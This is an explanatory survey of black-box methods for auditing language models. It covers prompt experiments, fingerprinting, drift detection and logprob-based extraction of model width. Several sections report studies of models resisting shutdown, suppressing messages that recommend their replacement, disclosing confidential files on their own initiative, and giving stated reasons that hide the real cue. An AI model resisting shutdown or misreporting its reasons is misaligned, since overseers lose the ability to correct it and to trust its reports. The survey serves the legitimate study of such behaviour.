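
Experimenters can vary settings the same way they vary words. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models playing a character in a game reveal things the character can't know. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who doesn't speak Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model playing the character receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows.

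Each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. A reply scores 1 if it names the object or place from its own scene and -1 if it names the twin's. Lucky guesses cancel out on average, so the mean score measures how much the hidden information affects the replies.

Five of the six closed models scored 9 points or less out of 100 in all four of the main conditions. When the scene gave only the character's languages, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26.0 on its lowest reasoning setting and 3.0 on the high setting, a fall of about 23 points (95% interval 18 to 28). On the high setting, it still passed on the information in every reply when the character did speak the language, so the fall doesn't just reflect a greater tendency to withhold information.

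To test whether Sonnet had misread the scenes, Zhang asked it in separate requests what the character could hear and understand. It answered correctly for 96.5% of scenes, and it translated the hidden words correctly 95% of the time. Misreading could therefore explain only a small part of the 26 points, unless Sonnet reads a scene less accurately while playing a character than when asked about it directly.

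The reasoning result comes from a single run with one closed model, Sonnet 5.5. Across seven models with public weights, turning reasoning on changed the average score for foreign speech by only 0.8 points, and in the opposite direction. The experiment supports a claim about Sonnet 5.5's reasoning setting, but gives little reason to expect the same effect in other models.

Zhang also found that seemingly trivial changes in formatting could matter. In a second set of scenes with a simpler layout, Gemma-4-31B, a model with public weights, never revealed speech that its character couldn't hear. Changing only how the prompt laid out the state of the scene raised its score from 0 to 62, and from 0 to 96 on 96 new scenes. Anyone who tested only one layout would have confidently drawn a conclusion that failed on the other. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reports that even changing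 letter case or a separator can drastically alter a model's output. The remedy is to randomise both the wording and the format of each request, and to report how much the effect varies between formats.

### Causes that act together

An experimenter who changes one feature at a time can miss causes that back each other up. Suppose the chatbot refuses any question that contains either "worm" or "infect". If a question contains both words, deleting either one changes nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly clear both. The solution is to test all four combinations. If r₁₁ is the refusal rate with both words, r₁₀ with only "worm", r₀₁ with only "infect" and r₀₀ with neither, the interaction is

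(r₁₁ − r₀₁) − (r₁₀ − r₀₀),

the difference between the effect of "worm" when "infect" is present and its effect when "infect" is absent. In this case it is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0), or −1.

Zhang found that changes to the prompt interacted in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model. Changing only the layout or only the character description left the model's score at zero, but changing both, along with the system prompt and the question, raised it to 21.

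In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson looked for several causes of one behaviour in Kimi K2.5. They had access to the model's weights but used only black-box methods. The model's task was to improve a company's email to investors, and one of the files it read revealed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as that from any other single edit. The rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several factors together.

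Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other factors were removed. Aditya and Gerson think stronger causes had hidden the effect of location. They may be right, but with fewer than about 400 runs per version, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since twelve yes-or-no features have 4,096 combinations. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, chose the values of twelve features at random for each run instead. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against its users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing it, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. They then fitted the equation

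log odds of unwanted action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where each c is the effect of one feature and b depends on the model and scenario. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. The teacher's 62% and 31% differ by an odds ratio of about 3.6.

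Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting that goal against the humans' goals, and telling the model not to do things people would disapprove of. The six features that affected what the model might gain from the unwanted action, such as a threat to replace it, accounted for slightly more than half of what the equation explained. But the equation has no terms for combinations of features, so each effect is an average over the settings of the other eleven.

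Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios produced almost no unwanted behaviour, so they adjusted them until some appeared. This can bias later comparisons. Suppose an experimenter adjusts a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. The rate would probably have fallen after almost any change, because the experimenter had tuned that exact wording to produce misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the risk of this bias by judging each adjustment on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

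### Shutdown resistance

The same approach can test a more alarming explanation, such as self-preservation. Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. The models might have been trying to preserve themselves or responding to conflicting instructions.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it, partway through, that requesting the next one would shut it down. They counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs:

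| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that the shutdown instruction takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the maths is finished | 100% |

The researchers wrote the priority instruction after reading the model's reasoning, which in the non-compliant runs always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. The instruction also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

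The threat to wipe and replace the model did not reduce compliance, as it should have if self-preservation were strong enough to override a clear instruction. This is good evidence against that explanation in this setting. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.3%.

Priority alone may not explain the rise from 84% to 100%. The new instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some earlier runs the model had tried to comply by doing nothing, which counted as a failure. Moving the shutdown to the end gives separate support for the priority explanation, since it removed the conflict without clarifying the instructions.

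Those 1,000 runs all used the same prompt. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's later results from more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind tried clarified prompts from Palisade's follow-up work in its own setup, and they worked less well than DeepMind's own clarified prompts. Clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance, but how much depends on the exact wording.

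A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that a model might still work out that avoiding shutdown helps it achieve its goals, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the investigators replied that the goal of finishing the current task was enough to explain the results, without a general drive to survive. Both accounts predict that resistance will disappear when the instruction is clear, so this experiment can't distinguish between them. Their predictions might differ if the model had no unfinished task and no instruction to shut down, but could still prevent a shutdown.

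### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. In 33% of the non-compliant runs in the shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When Gemini had received the instruction in advance, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but its reasoning included this possibility in 89% of them. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

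Aditya and Gerson compared runs in which Kimi K2.5's reasoning mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't, and found almost the same behaviour in both. This suggests that suspecting a test had little effect on behaviour, but it is not conclusive, because the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups and a model might recognise a test without writing that it has. The comparison is often impossible with closed models. Järviniemi and colleagues left many models out of a similar analysis because they could see only summaries of the reasoning, or none at all.

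A better test is to vary the clues that a scenario is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues randomly changed the label that models had to put around their reasoning. One label, SCRATCHPAD_REASONING, which is common in published safety tests, had a small effect on the most capable group of models. An outsider could also vary clues such as invented company names or suspiciously tidy files. If making the scenario more realistic changes the effect of interest, the earlier result may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

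### Finding which words matter

In the experiments so far, the experimenter has had to guess which feature to change. Attribution methods try to narrow the search by scoring each part of a prompt for its influence on the reply. Many need access to the network's internals, but some need only its input and output text.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace each token with others of similar meaning and check whether the replies change. To find similar tokens they use embeddings, lists of numbers in which words with related meanings are close together. They sample many replies to the original prompt and to each altered prompt, convert the replies to embeddings as well, and calculate

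E = 2 d(Y, Y′) − d(Y, Y) − d(Y′, Y′).

Here d is the average distance between pairs of replies, Y is the set of replies to the original prompt and Y′ is the set of replies to the altered one. If the swap has no effect, replies to the two prompts differ about as much as replies to the same prompt do, and E is close to zero. In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the replies depend on the person's name, which should be irrelevant.

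Each score comes from actual changes to the prompt, so a high one is evidence of an input cause. A low score is harder to interpret. The nearest neighbour of "worm" may be "virus", and if the chatbot refuses questions about both, swapping them will make "worm" look unimportant. The method also takes many requests. A prompt of 30 tokens, with three neighbours per token and 20 replies each, would need 1,800, plus 20 for the original prompt.

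In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) explain a model's replies at the level of sentences, without sending it new requests for each explanation. They collect the model's replies to many prompts and train a second, much smaller model to recognise which prompts and replies belong together. They then train a third model to pick out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence in the reply.

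They describe the result as observational, not causal. If questions about malware often include one sentence mentioning worms and another requesting step-by-step detail, the smaller models could associate refusals with either. The method can suggest which sentence to test, but the experimenter still has to remove it and compare the replies.

### Stated reasons as hypotheses

Asking the model is an easier way to get possible explanations. The one it gives may be right, but it needs testing like any other. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer was always option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons for their choices, almost never mentioning the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 likewise did not mention the planted note about Abraham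 Lincoln to the user.

Aditya and Gerson found a subtler mismatch in 2026. When Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance, it gave several reasons at once. The ethical content had the largest measured effect, but ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. The disclosure rate ranged from 88% when the email would go to the company's board to 11% when it would go to its landlords. The rates of 23% for a regulator and 29% for a reporter are hard to reconcile with a purely ethical motive, and no single stated reason would have predicted the whole pattern.

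An experimenter can measure how often a model leaves a cue out of its explanation. Suppose that adding a hint to a multiple-choice question raises the number of replies that choose B from 20 in 100 to 60 in 100. If the hint never pushes replies away from B, about 40 of the 60 are due to the hint, although nobody can tell which. If only 6 of the 60 mention the hint, at least 34 replies changed because of it but gave some other reason. With a closed model, this method covers only the explanation or reasoning that the customer can see.

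Displayed reasoning is still useful as a source of hypotheses. In the shutdown experiment, it suggested that the model was trying to protect its unfinished work, and the researchers then tested that idea by changing the instructions. *Model Incrimination* also recommends forming hypotheses first and then testing them. If the chatbot's stated reason for refusing the teacher's question is that it asked for technical detail, the teacher can send versions with and without that request. If the refusal rate doesn't change, either the stated reason was wrong or something else in the question was enough to cause a refusal on its own.

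### The claim an experiment supports

A successful experiment establishes an input cause, which is level 2 on the scale of confidence. It can also rule out a rival explanation, as the experiment on the threat of replacement ruled out a strong drive to survive, but it usually doesn't show why the feature matters. UK AISI, the institute behind *Propensity Inference*, says in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* that it has less evidence about why its changes had the effects they did. A conflict of goals might lead a model to delete messages because the model is pursuing its own goals, or because the conflict makes deletion a more obvious option.

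The teacher's claim should also be about the service as a whole on the test dates, and only about the kinds of question and format tested. If the 400 requests came from one question, the teacher can say that replacing "program" with "worm" in that question raised this service's refusal rate by about 31 percentage points (95% interval 22 to 40) at these settings and on these dates. If they came from a random sample of history questions about worms, the teacher can make the claim about such questions in general, with an interval that allows for the differences between them.

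## Repeated sampling: which system is answering and whether it has changed

The results of an input experiment apply to the system that answered on the test dates, so anyone who relies on them later needs to know whether the same system is still answering. Suppose the chatbot refused 124 of the teacher's 200 worm questions in June and refuses 96 of 200 in September. The refusal rate has fallen from 62% to 48%, and the 95% interval for the fall is about 4 to 24 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

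A cheaper model might refuse just as often but get the history wrong, so comparing refusal rates would miss the change. To catch any kind of change, the teacher would have to compare the full output distributions, p(Y | x, s, θ), on the two dates. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible reply, because with 25 prompts and replies of 50 tokens, a model from Meta's Llama-3 family has more than 10²⁵⁶ possible pairs of prompt and reply. But an auditor can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution without estimating those probabilities.

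### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to two endpoints (addresses where a service answers requests), one the reference and the other the suspect. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run the reference on their own computers. For a closed model, the reference has to be the developer's own API, or replies saved from the same API earlier. In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 short Wikipedia passages as prompts and collected about ten continuations of each from both sides, at temperature 1.

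The auditor then takes every pair of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If A is the set of reference replies, B the set of suspect replies, and S the average count over pairs, the test statistic is

M = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B).

M estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. It has the same form as Rauba and colleagues' E but uses similarities instead of distances, which reverses the signs. If the endpoints share a distribution, replies from different endpoints resemble each other about as much as replies from the same endpoint, so M is close to zero.

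A permutation test shows how large M has to be to suggest that the endpoints differ. If the endpoints share a distribution, the labels A and B are arbitrary, so the auditor shuffles them many times and calculates M after each shuffle. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which M is at least as large as the original value.

Suppose the auditor sends one prompt to each endpoint four times and compares only the first words of the replies. All four reference replies begin with "The", while three of the suspect's begin with "Sorry" and one with "The". M is 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. There are 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four, and 10 of them give an M of at least 1, so the p-value is 0.14. If all four of the suspect's replies began with "Sorry", M would be 2, only 2 of the 70 divisions would give an M that large, and the p-value would be about 0.03.

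An auditor who raises the alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 accepts a false-alarm rate of about 5%. When Gao and colleagues compared models with themselves, they got false alarms in 4% to 7% of tests. They also altered models in known ways, such as quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to cut costs. This let them measure the test's power, the probability of an alarm when the distributions differ. The median power was 77.4%.

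Results varied widely around that median. The test always detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B, but it detected an 8-bit version of the smaller Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, hardly more often than it raised false alarms. Many APIs return text without the tokens, so auditors often have to compare characters, which is harder. Collecting more replies helps. When the test compared characters, its power to detect an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B rose from 30% with ten replies per prompt to 96% with fifty.

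More replies can't reveal a difference that the statistic doesn't measure. Suppose one endpoint answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "red pear" and "green apple". Each word is equally common at each position for both endpoints, so M would stay near zero however many replies were sampled.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1, and 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Companies often save resources by serving a 16-bit version of a model, which is nearly harmless, so the audit flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both that version and the full-precision weights. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its replies also looked less varied than the original's,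 which a change of settings could explain, so Perplexity hadn't necessarily swapped the model.

### Noise on a shared service

A simpler check is to save one reply to each question and see whether the service gives it again the next day. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tried this with 100 requests, each asking a model to rank ten candidates. They had decided in advance that 99% of the rankings should stay the same, but only 78 of the 100 matched when they sent identical requests a day later. The version name and other details returned by the service had not changed.

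They first called this overnight drift. Then they sent the requests five times on each of two days and found median agreement of 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Almost all the disagreement was ordinary variation between runs, which anyone with only the first two runs could easily have mistaken for a change in the system.

Shared services process many customers' requests in batches, and batch size can alter the arithmetic just enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. Zhu and Zhang also ran a model on their own server, using software meant to prevent this. Among well-formed replies, 98.7% of rankings agreed while the server was quiet and 89% while it was also handling eight other streams of requests. They don't claim that batching caused the disagreement on the commercial services, whose load outsiders can't see.

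Median same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88% across four commercial providers. OpenAI's API returned a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind a reply, but it took 19 different values in one day. Replies with the same fingerprint agreed 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% for replies with different fingerprints, so the fingerprint did not help predict stability.

A full ranking of ten candidates is an unusually sensitive output, because swapping any two of them counts as a mismatch. The top choice stayed the same in 95 of the original 100 replays. A two-sample test allows for some noise by comparing the variation between endpoints with the variation within each one, but noise can also differ from day to day. In a later five-day round, median agreement within a day ranged from 78% to 82.5%. If an auditor collects the reference replies on Monday and the suspect replies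 on Tuesday, the test might mistake a difference between the days for a difference between the endpoints. Alternating requests between the two endpoints avoids this. To compare June with September, an auditor should sample on several days in each month. Testing every day at the 5% level would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### One alarm, several causes

An alarm is evidence that the outputs differ. Concluding that the service is using a different model takes more evidence, and concluding that a particular change caused the difference takes still more. Gao and colleagues could trigger their test by fine-tuning a model, quantising it or changing its temperature. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) also reports a finding from *AgentProv* (2026) that model equality testing rejects honest endpoints 67% of the time when the provider adds a system prompt.

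| Change | Are the weights the same? | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 42 steps | No | Alarm in more than half of tests |
| Quantising Llama-3.1 8B to 4 bits | The same weights, stored less precisely | Alarm in every test |
| Setting the temperature to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 | Yes | Alarm in at least 97% of tests |
| Adding a hidden system prompt | Yes | Alarm in 67% of tests |
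| Routing some requests to another model | Only for the other requests | Depends on the share and on how different the other model is |

*AgentProv* proposes comparing the tools a model chooses, such as web search, instead of the text it writes. This comparison was less sensitive to changes in deployment, but it still needs a trusted reference and can't prove which model is answering.

A test that finds no difference is also weak evidence that there is none. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, and warns that a pass does not guarantee honest service because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

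### Recognising a model by its answers

A two-sample test can't name the model that is answering, but model fingerprinting sometimes can. Parikh uses requests such as "Name a smell", with one-word answers. Where most models say "lavender", one may keep saying "petrichor". Parikh recorded eight answers per question from each of 94 models and estimated the probability that a model gives a particular answer as

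(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V),

where n is the number of times the model gave that answer in N attempts, and V is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. Suppose a model said "petrichor" six times out of eight and V is 20. Its probability is 6.1/10, or 0.61, while a model that never said it gets 0.1/10, or 0.01. A single "petrichor" therefore multiplies the odds between the two models by 61. Parikh multiplies these probabilities over all the questions and picks the model with the highest result.

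The method identified the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time with forty answers and 78.2% with twenty, compared with 1.1% for guessing. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and the method assigns any model outside the 94 to the nearest profile. A dishonest provider could also evade detection by recognising the published questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

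In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. They ask the reference model to propose them, ask it about each one again with different wordings or settings, and keep those for which its answer never changes, even if it is wrong. A stable mistake is especially useful because other models are less likely to share it. When they later asked four models such questions again, each repeated its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them only 44% to 79%.

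They next measure how often the reference disagrees with its recorded answers and take a cautious upper estimate of that rate. If it disagrees on 8 of 100 questions, the 99% upper limit is about 17%. They then calculate how likely the suspect's number of disagreements would be at that rate. In this example, they would flag the suspect if it disagreed on 24 or more questions.

In tests on 16 commercial endpoints, Fang and colleagues' method detected all 155 cases where a model was replaced by another in the same or a lower price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, though from those comparisons alone the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. It also raised none in 30 further comparisons with varied prompts and settings. In simulations, an extended version detected 95% of resellers that sent only 15% of requests to another model. When the test was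 run on 28 endpoints at six real resellers, 7 failed.

The method assumes that the official API is genuine and that errors on different questions are independent. Errors may well be related, since a model that is wrong about the length of one river may be wrong about its tributaries too. A reseller that recognises the questions can forward them to the real model, but auditors can make the questions harder to recognise by generating new ones.

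### Following a mismatch to its cause

Parikh also audited 96 endpoints at which companies served 13 models with public weights through OpenRouter. Answers from 22 endpoints differed from those of other providers of the same model. Yet 18 of the 22 still matched the claimed model better than any of the 93 other models, so there was no sign that they were serving a different model. Reasoning settings explained some of the variation. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every call and three never did.

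The remaining four endpoints seemed to be serving the wrong model, and Parikh investigated each one. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like that model's predecessor, Kimi K2. It also billed 19 more input tokens than other providers for the same question, which suggested a hidden prompt. When Parikh sent a system prompt, the surplus fell to one token, presumably because the new prompt replaced the hidden one. The answers still resembled K2's, so the hidden prompt probably didn't cause the resemblance.

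Unlike the others, this endpoint did not reason before answering. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the others, the three that gave usable answers also looked like K2. The suspect endpoint was therefore probably serving K2.5 without reasoning, although K2 itself would have given the same answers. On the scale of confidence, Parikh had ruled out one rival cause and shown that another was plausible.

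The evidence against an endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick was stronger. Of the 94 models compared, Google's Gemma 4 gave the most similar answers to the endpoint's, and Maverick ranked 91st. When asked its name three times, the endpoint answered Gemma 4 twice. It also billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens for three messages, the same as providers of Gemma 4, while other providers of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21. The endpoint's provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Parikh could not resolve the other two cases.

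These comparisons depended on having several companies serve the same public weights. With a closed model, an auditor may have no other provider to compare, but bills can reveal a hidden prompt. The same question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Because the requests went through OpenRouter, Parikh could not tell who had added the text. Five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the current date even though no extra text was billed, so a normal bill doesn't rule out hidden context.

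### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

A public argument about GPT-4 shows how a real change in outputs can lead to the wrong explanation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first experiment with primes, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

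In AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that a test with only primes can't show whether a model is able to identify primes or just habitually gives the same answer. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "composite" (not prime) scores zero. They argued that GPT-4 had switched from the first habit to the second, and that all four model versions tested were guessing.

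In a revised study, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version answered "composite" about 99% of the time, as Narayanan and Kapoor had said. But their explanation doesn't fit the March version, which would have scored about 50% if it had nearly always answered "prime".

The prompt had asked GPT-4 to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, working through possible divisors, while the June version wrote about four, little more than "No". Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June. Its score therefore fell by 33 points with the instruction and only 9 without it, which suggests that most of the larger fall happened because the June version no longer wrote out the steps.

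The June version might still have identified primes if someone had found a prompt that made it work through each number. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of lost capability. The revised results are consistent with that conclusion but contradict their claim that every version was guessing.

### Version changes as natural experiments

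A version change can serve as a natural experiment, in which someone other than the researcher makes a change at a known time. Chen and colleagues could query both versions because OpenAI still offered them under dated names. If the versions behave differently under the same conditions, some difference between them must be the cause. That difference could be in the fine-tuning data, the rewards or a default instruction, and the developer may have changed all three.

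Once the old version has gone, the researcher can only compare saved replies with new ones, and any other change to the service in between may explain the difference. A second model on the same service, which the developer has not updated, can help separate these causes. Suppose the chatbot's refusal rate rises from 20% to 62% on the day its developer releases a new version, while the second model's rate rises from 20% to 25%. If a new filter or other service-wide change affected both models equally, it would account for 5 of the 42 points, leaving 37 for the new version. This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, fails if the developer applied the filter only to the new model.

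Repeated sampling alone can't separate the effects of changes made at the same time. If new weights and a new system prompt arrive together, either could explain a jump that day, and more samples only measure the jump more precisely. If the prompt changes in May and the weights in June, a jump in May points to the prompt. An outsider can sometimes test a suspected instruction by adding it to the old version. If the refusals then rise to 62%, the instruction is a plausible cause, but new training could have had the same effect.

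Even separate release dates help only if nothing else changed at the same time. Zhu and Zhang cite Anthropic's documentation, according to which the weights behind a fixed model name stay the same, but the infrastructure around them may change and cause "minor differences in observable behavior". An outsider who sees a jump on a release date therefore usually has a plausible cause at level 4, and needs the developer's record of everything that changed that day to establish more.

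## What token probabilities reveal

Input experiments and repeated sampling both estimate probabilities by counting replies. When a service returns logprobs, an outsider can read some of those probabilities directly, which makes rare events much easier to measure.

### One request instead of thousands

Suppose another chatbot almost always answers the teacher's question, but opens with "Sorry" in one reply in 1,000 when the question says "program" and one in 100 when it says "worm". With logprobs, the teacher can send each version just once and see that "worm" makes this opening ten times as likely. The logprob of "Sorry" is −6.9 with "program" and −4.6 with "worm", which are the natural logarithms of 0.001 and 0.01.

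Without logprobs, the teacher has to count. With n replies per wording, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.99)/n ) ≈ 0.104/√n.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the teacher needs about 1,050 replies per wording, enough to make the true gap of 0.009 about 2.8 standard errors. Measuring the smaller probability accurately takes far more replies. Estimating a probability p to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − p)/p replies, or about 96,000 when p is 0.001.

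A logprob covers only one token, and refusals can open in several ways. The teacher can add the probabilities of different openings, but "I" might begin either "I can't help with that" or "I remember that worm", so it helps to read some complete replies first. The result is still level 2 evidence of an input cause on the scale of confidence, but with a much smaller margin of error.

Logprobs can also help test for an output filter. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier experiments, which refuses 62% of questions containing "worm", opens all its refusals with "Sorry". If the average probability of "Sorry" as the first word of replies to these questions is about 0.62 at temperature 1, the model's own output accounts for the refusals. If the average is 0.05, another component probably writes most of them. This test can't distinguish refusals caused by training from those caused by a hidden system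 prompt.

### Preferences that never reach the text

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives an example in which Google's Gemini labels a doubtful remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. The logprobs are −0.02 for "Neutral", −4.82 for "Positive" and −5.63 for "Negative", which correspond to probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. "Positive" and "Negative" form a minimal pair, two continuations that differ in one respect and follow the same prompt. The model's preference between them is

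log p(Positive) − log p(Negative) = −4.82 − (−5.63) = 0.81,

so "Positive" is about 2.2 times as likely. At temperature zero this preference would never appear in the text, because the model would practically always answer "Neutral". At temperature 1, only about one reply in 86 would be "Positive" or "Negative", and an auditor would need more than 4,000 replies for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

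An auditor can also use token probabilities to compare prompts. Suppose a model rates two job applications, identical except for the name, and answers 7 out of 10 for both at temperature zero. For the first name, the probabilities of 6, 7 and 8 are 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, so the average rating is 7.35. For the second, they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, so the average is 6.75. Changing the name lowered the average by 0.6 points without changing the answer.

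Asking a model to state its token probabilities is a poor substitute for reading them from the API. Michaelov and colleagues note that a model has no direct access to its own output distribution, so the probabilities it states may not match the real ones.

Logprobs show how likely each rating was, but not why the name changed the rating. Dong therefore goes too far in claiming that with logprobs the model's reasoning "is no longer a black box".

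Researchers also can't measure every pair they want to. In the camping example, "leaves" and "water" may both be missing from the short list of likely tokens that the service returns. OpenAI's API used to return logprobs for text in the prompt, so a researcher could send both complete sentences, add up the logprobs in each and compare the totals. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI removed this option in 2023. Some tests of whether a text was in the training data rely on similar totals.

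### Measuring a model's width

Token probabilities can clearly reveal one fact about a network's structure. In a typical language model, as in the family Nielsen and colleagues studied, a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The scores are z = Wh, where the hidden vector h is a list of d numbers computed from the text so far, and the output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

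The number d is the model's width, usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The scores therefore have far less freedom than their number suggests. A toy model with a width of two and four tokens shows why:

| Token | Row of W | Score for prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Score for prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Score for prompt C, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
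| "Sorry" | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| "A" | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| "Worms" | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the three columns of scores will notice that C is the sum of A and B. The scores for any further prompt would be a weighted sum of A and B, because two numbers determine all four scores, so the columns span only two dimensions. Their singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction, are about 12.5, 2.9 and 0. With real models, rounding makes the last values tiny instead of zero, so researchers collect more than d columns and look for a sharp drop in the singular values.

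Services return logprobs instead of scores, but for each prompt a logprob is just the score minus a constant, so differences between tokens survive. The short lists were a bigger obstacle. Carlini and colleagues overcame it with logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to a token's score. A large bias B brought four more tokens into the top five, beside the likeliest token R. If y is a returned logprob, then

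z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Repeating this with other tokens gave as many scores as they needed.

Carlini and colleagues first tested the rank method on six models with public weights, and their estimates were within one of the true width for five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then measured widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of $1 or $2 each. OpenAI confirmed these figures. It also confirmed the widths they found for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but asked them not to publish those. They recovered the whole output matrices of ada and babbage, apart from an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12 respectively.

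Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently applied the idea to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider and developers often choose powers of two. The first reason is sound, but developers don't always choose powers of two (babbage-002's width is 1,536). The exact width is therefore still a guess, and so is their estimate of about 7 billion active parameters, which is based on it.

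OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block these measurements or make them more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested refusing requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, since the method costs about ten times as much without the combination. They also showed how a provider could fake a larger width by adding meaningless dimensions to the output layer. Finlayson and colleagues want providers to keep the API features so customers can audit the models they pay for.

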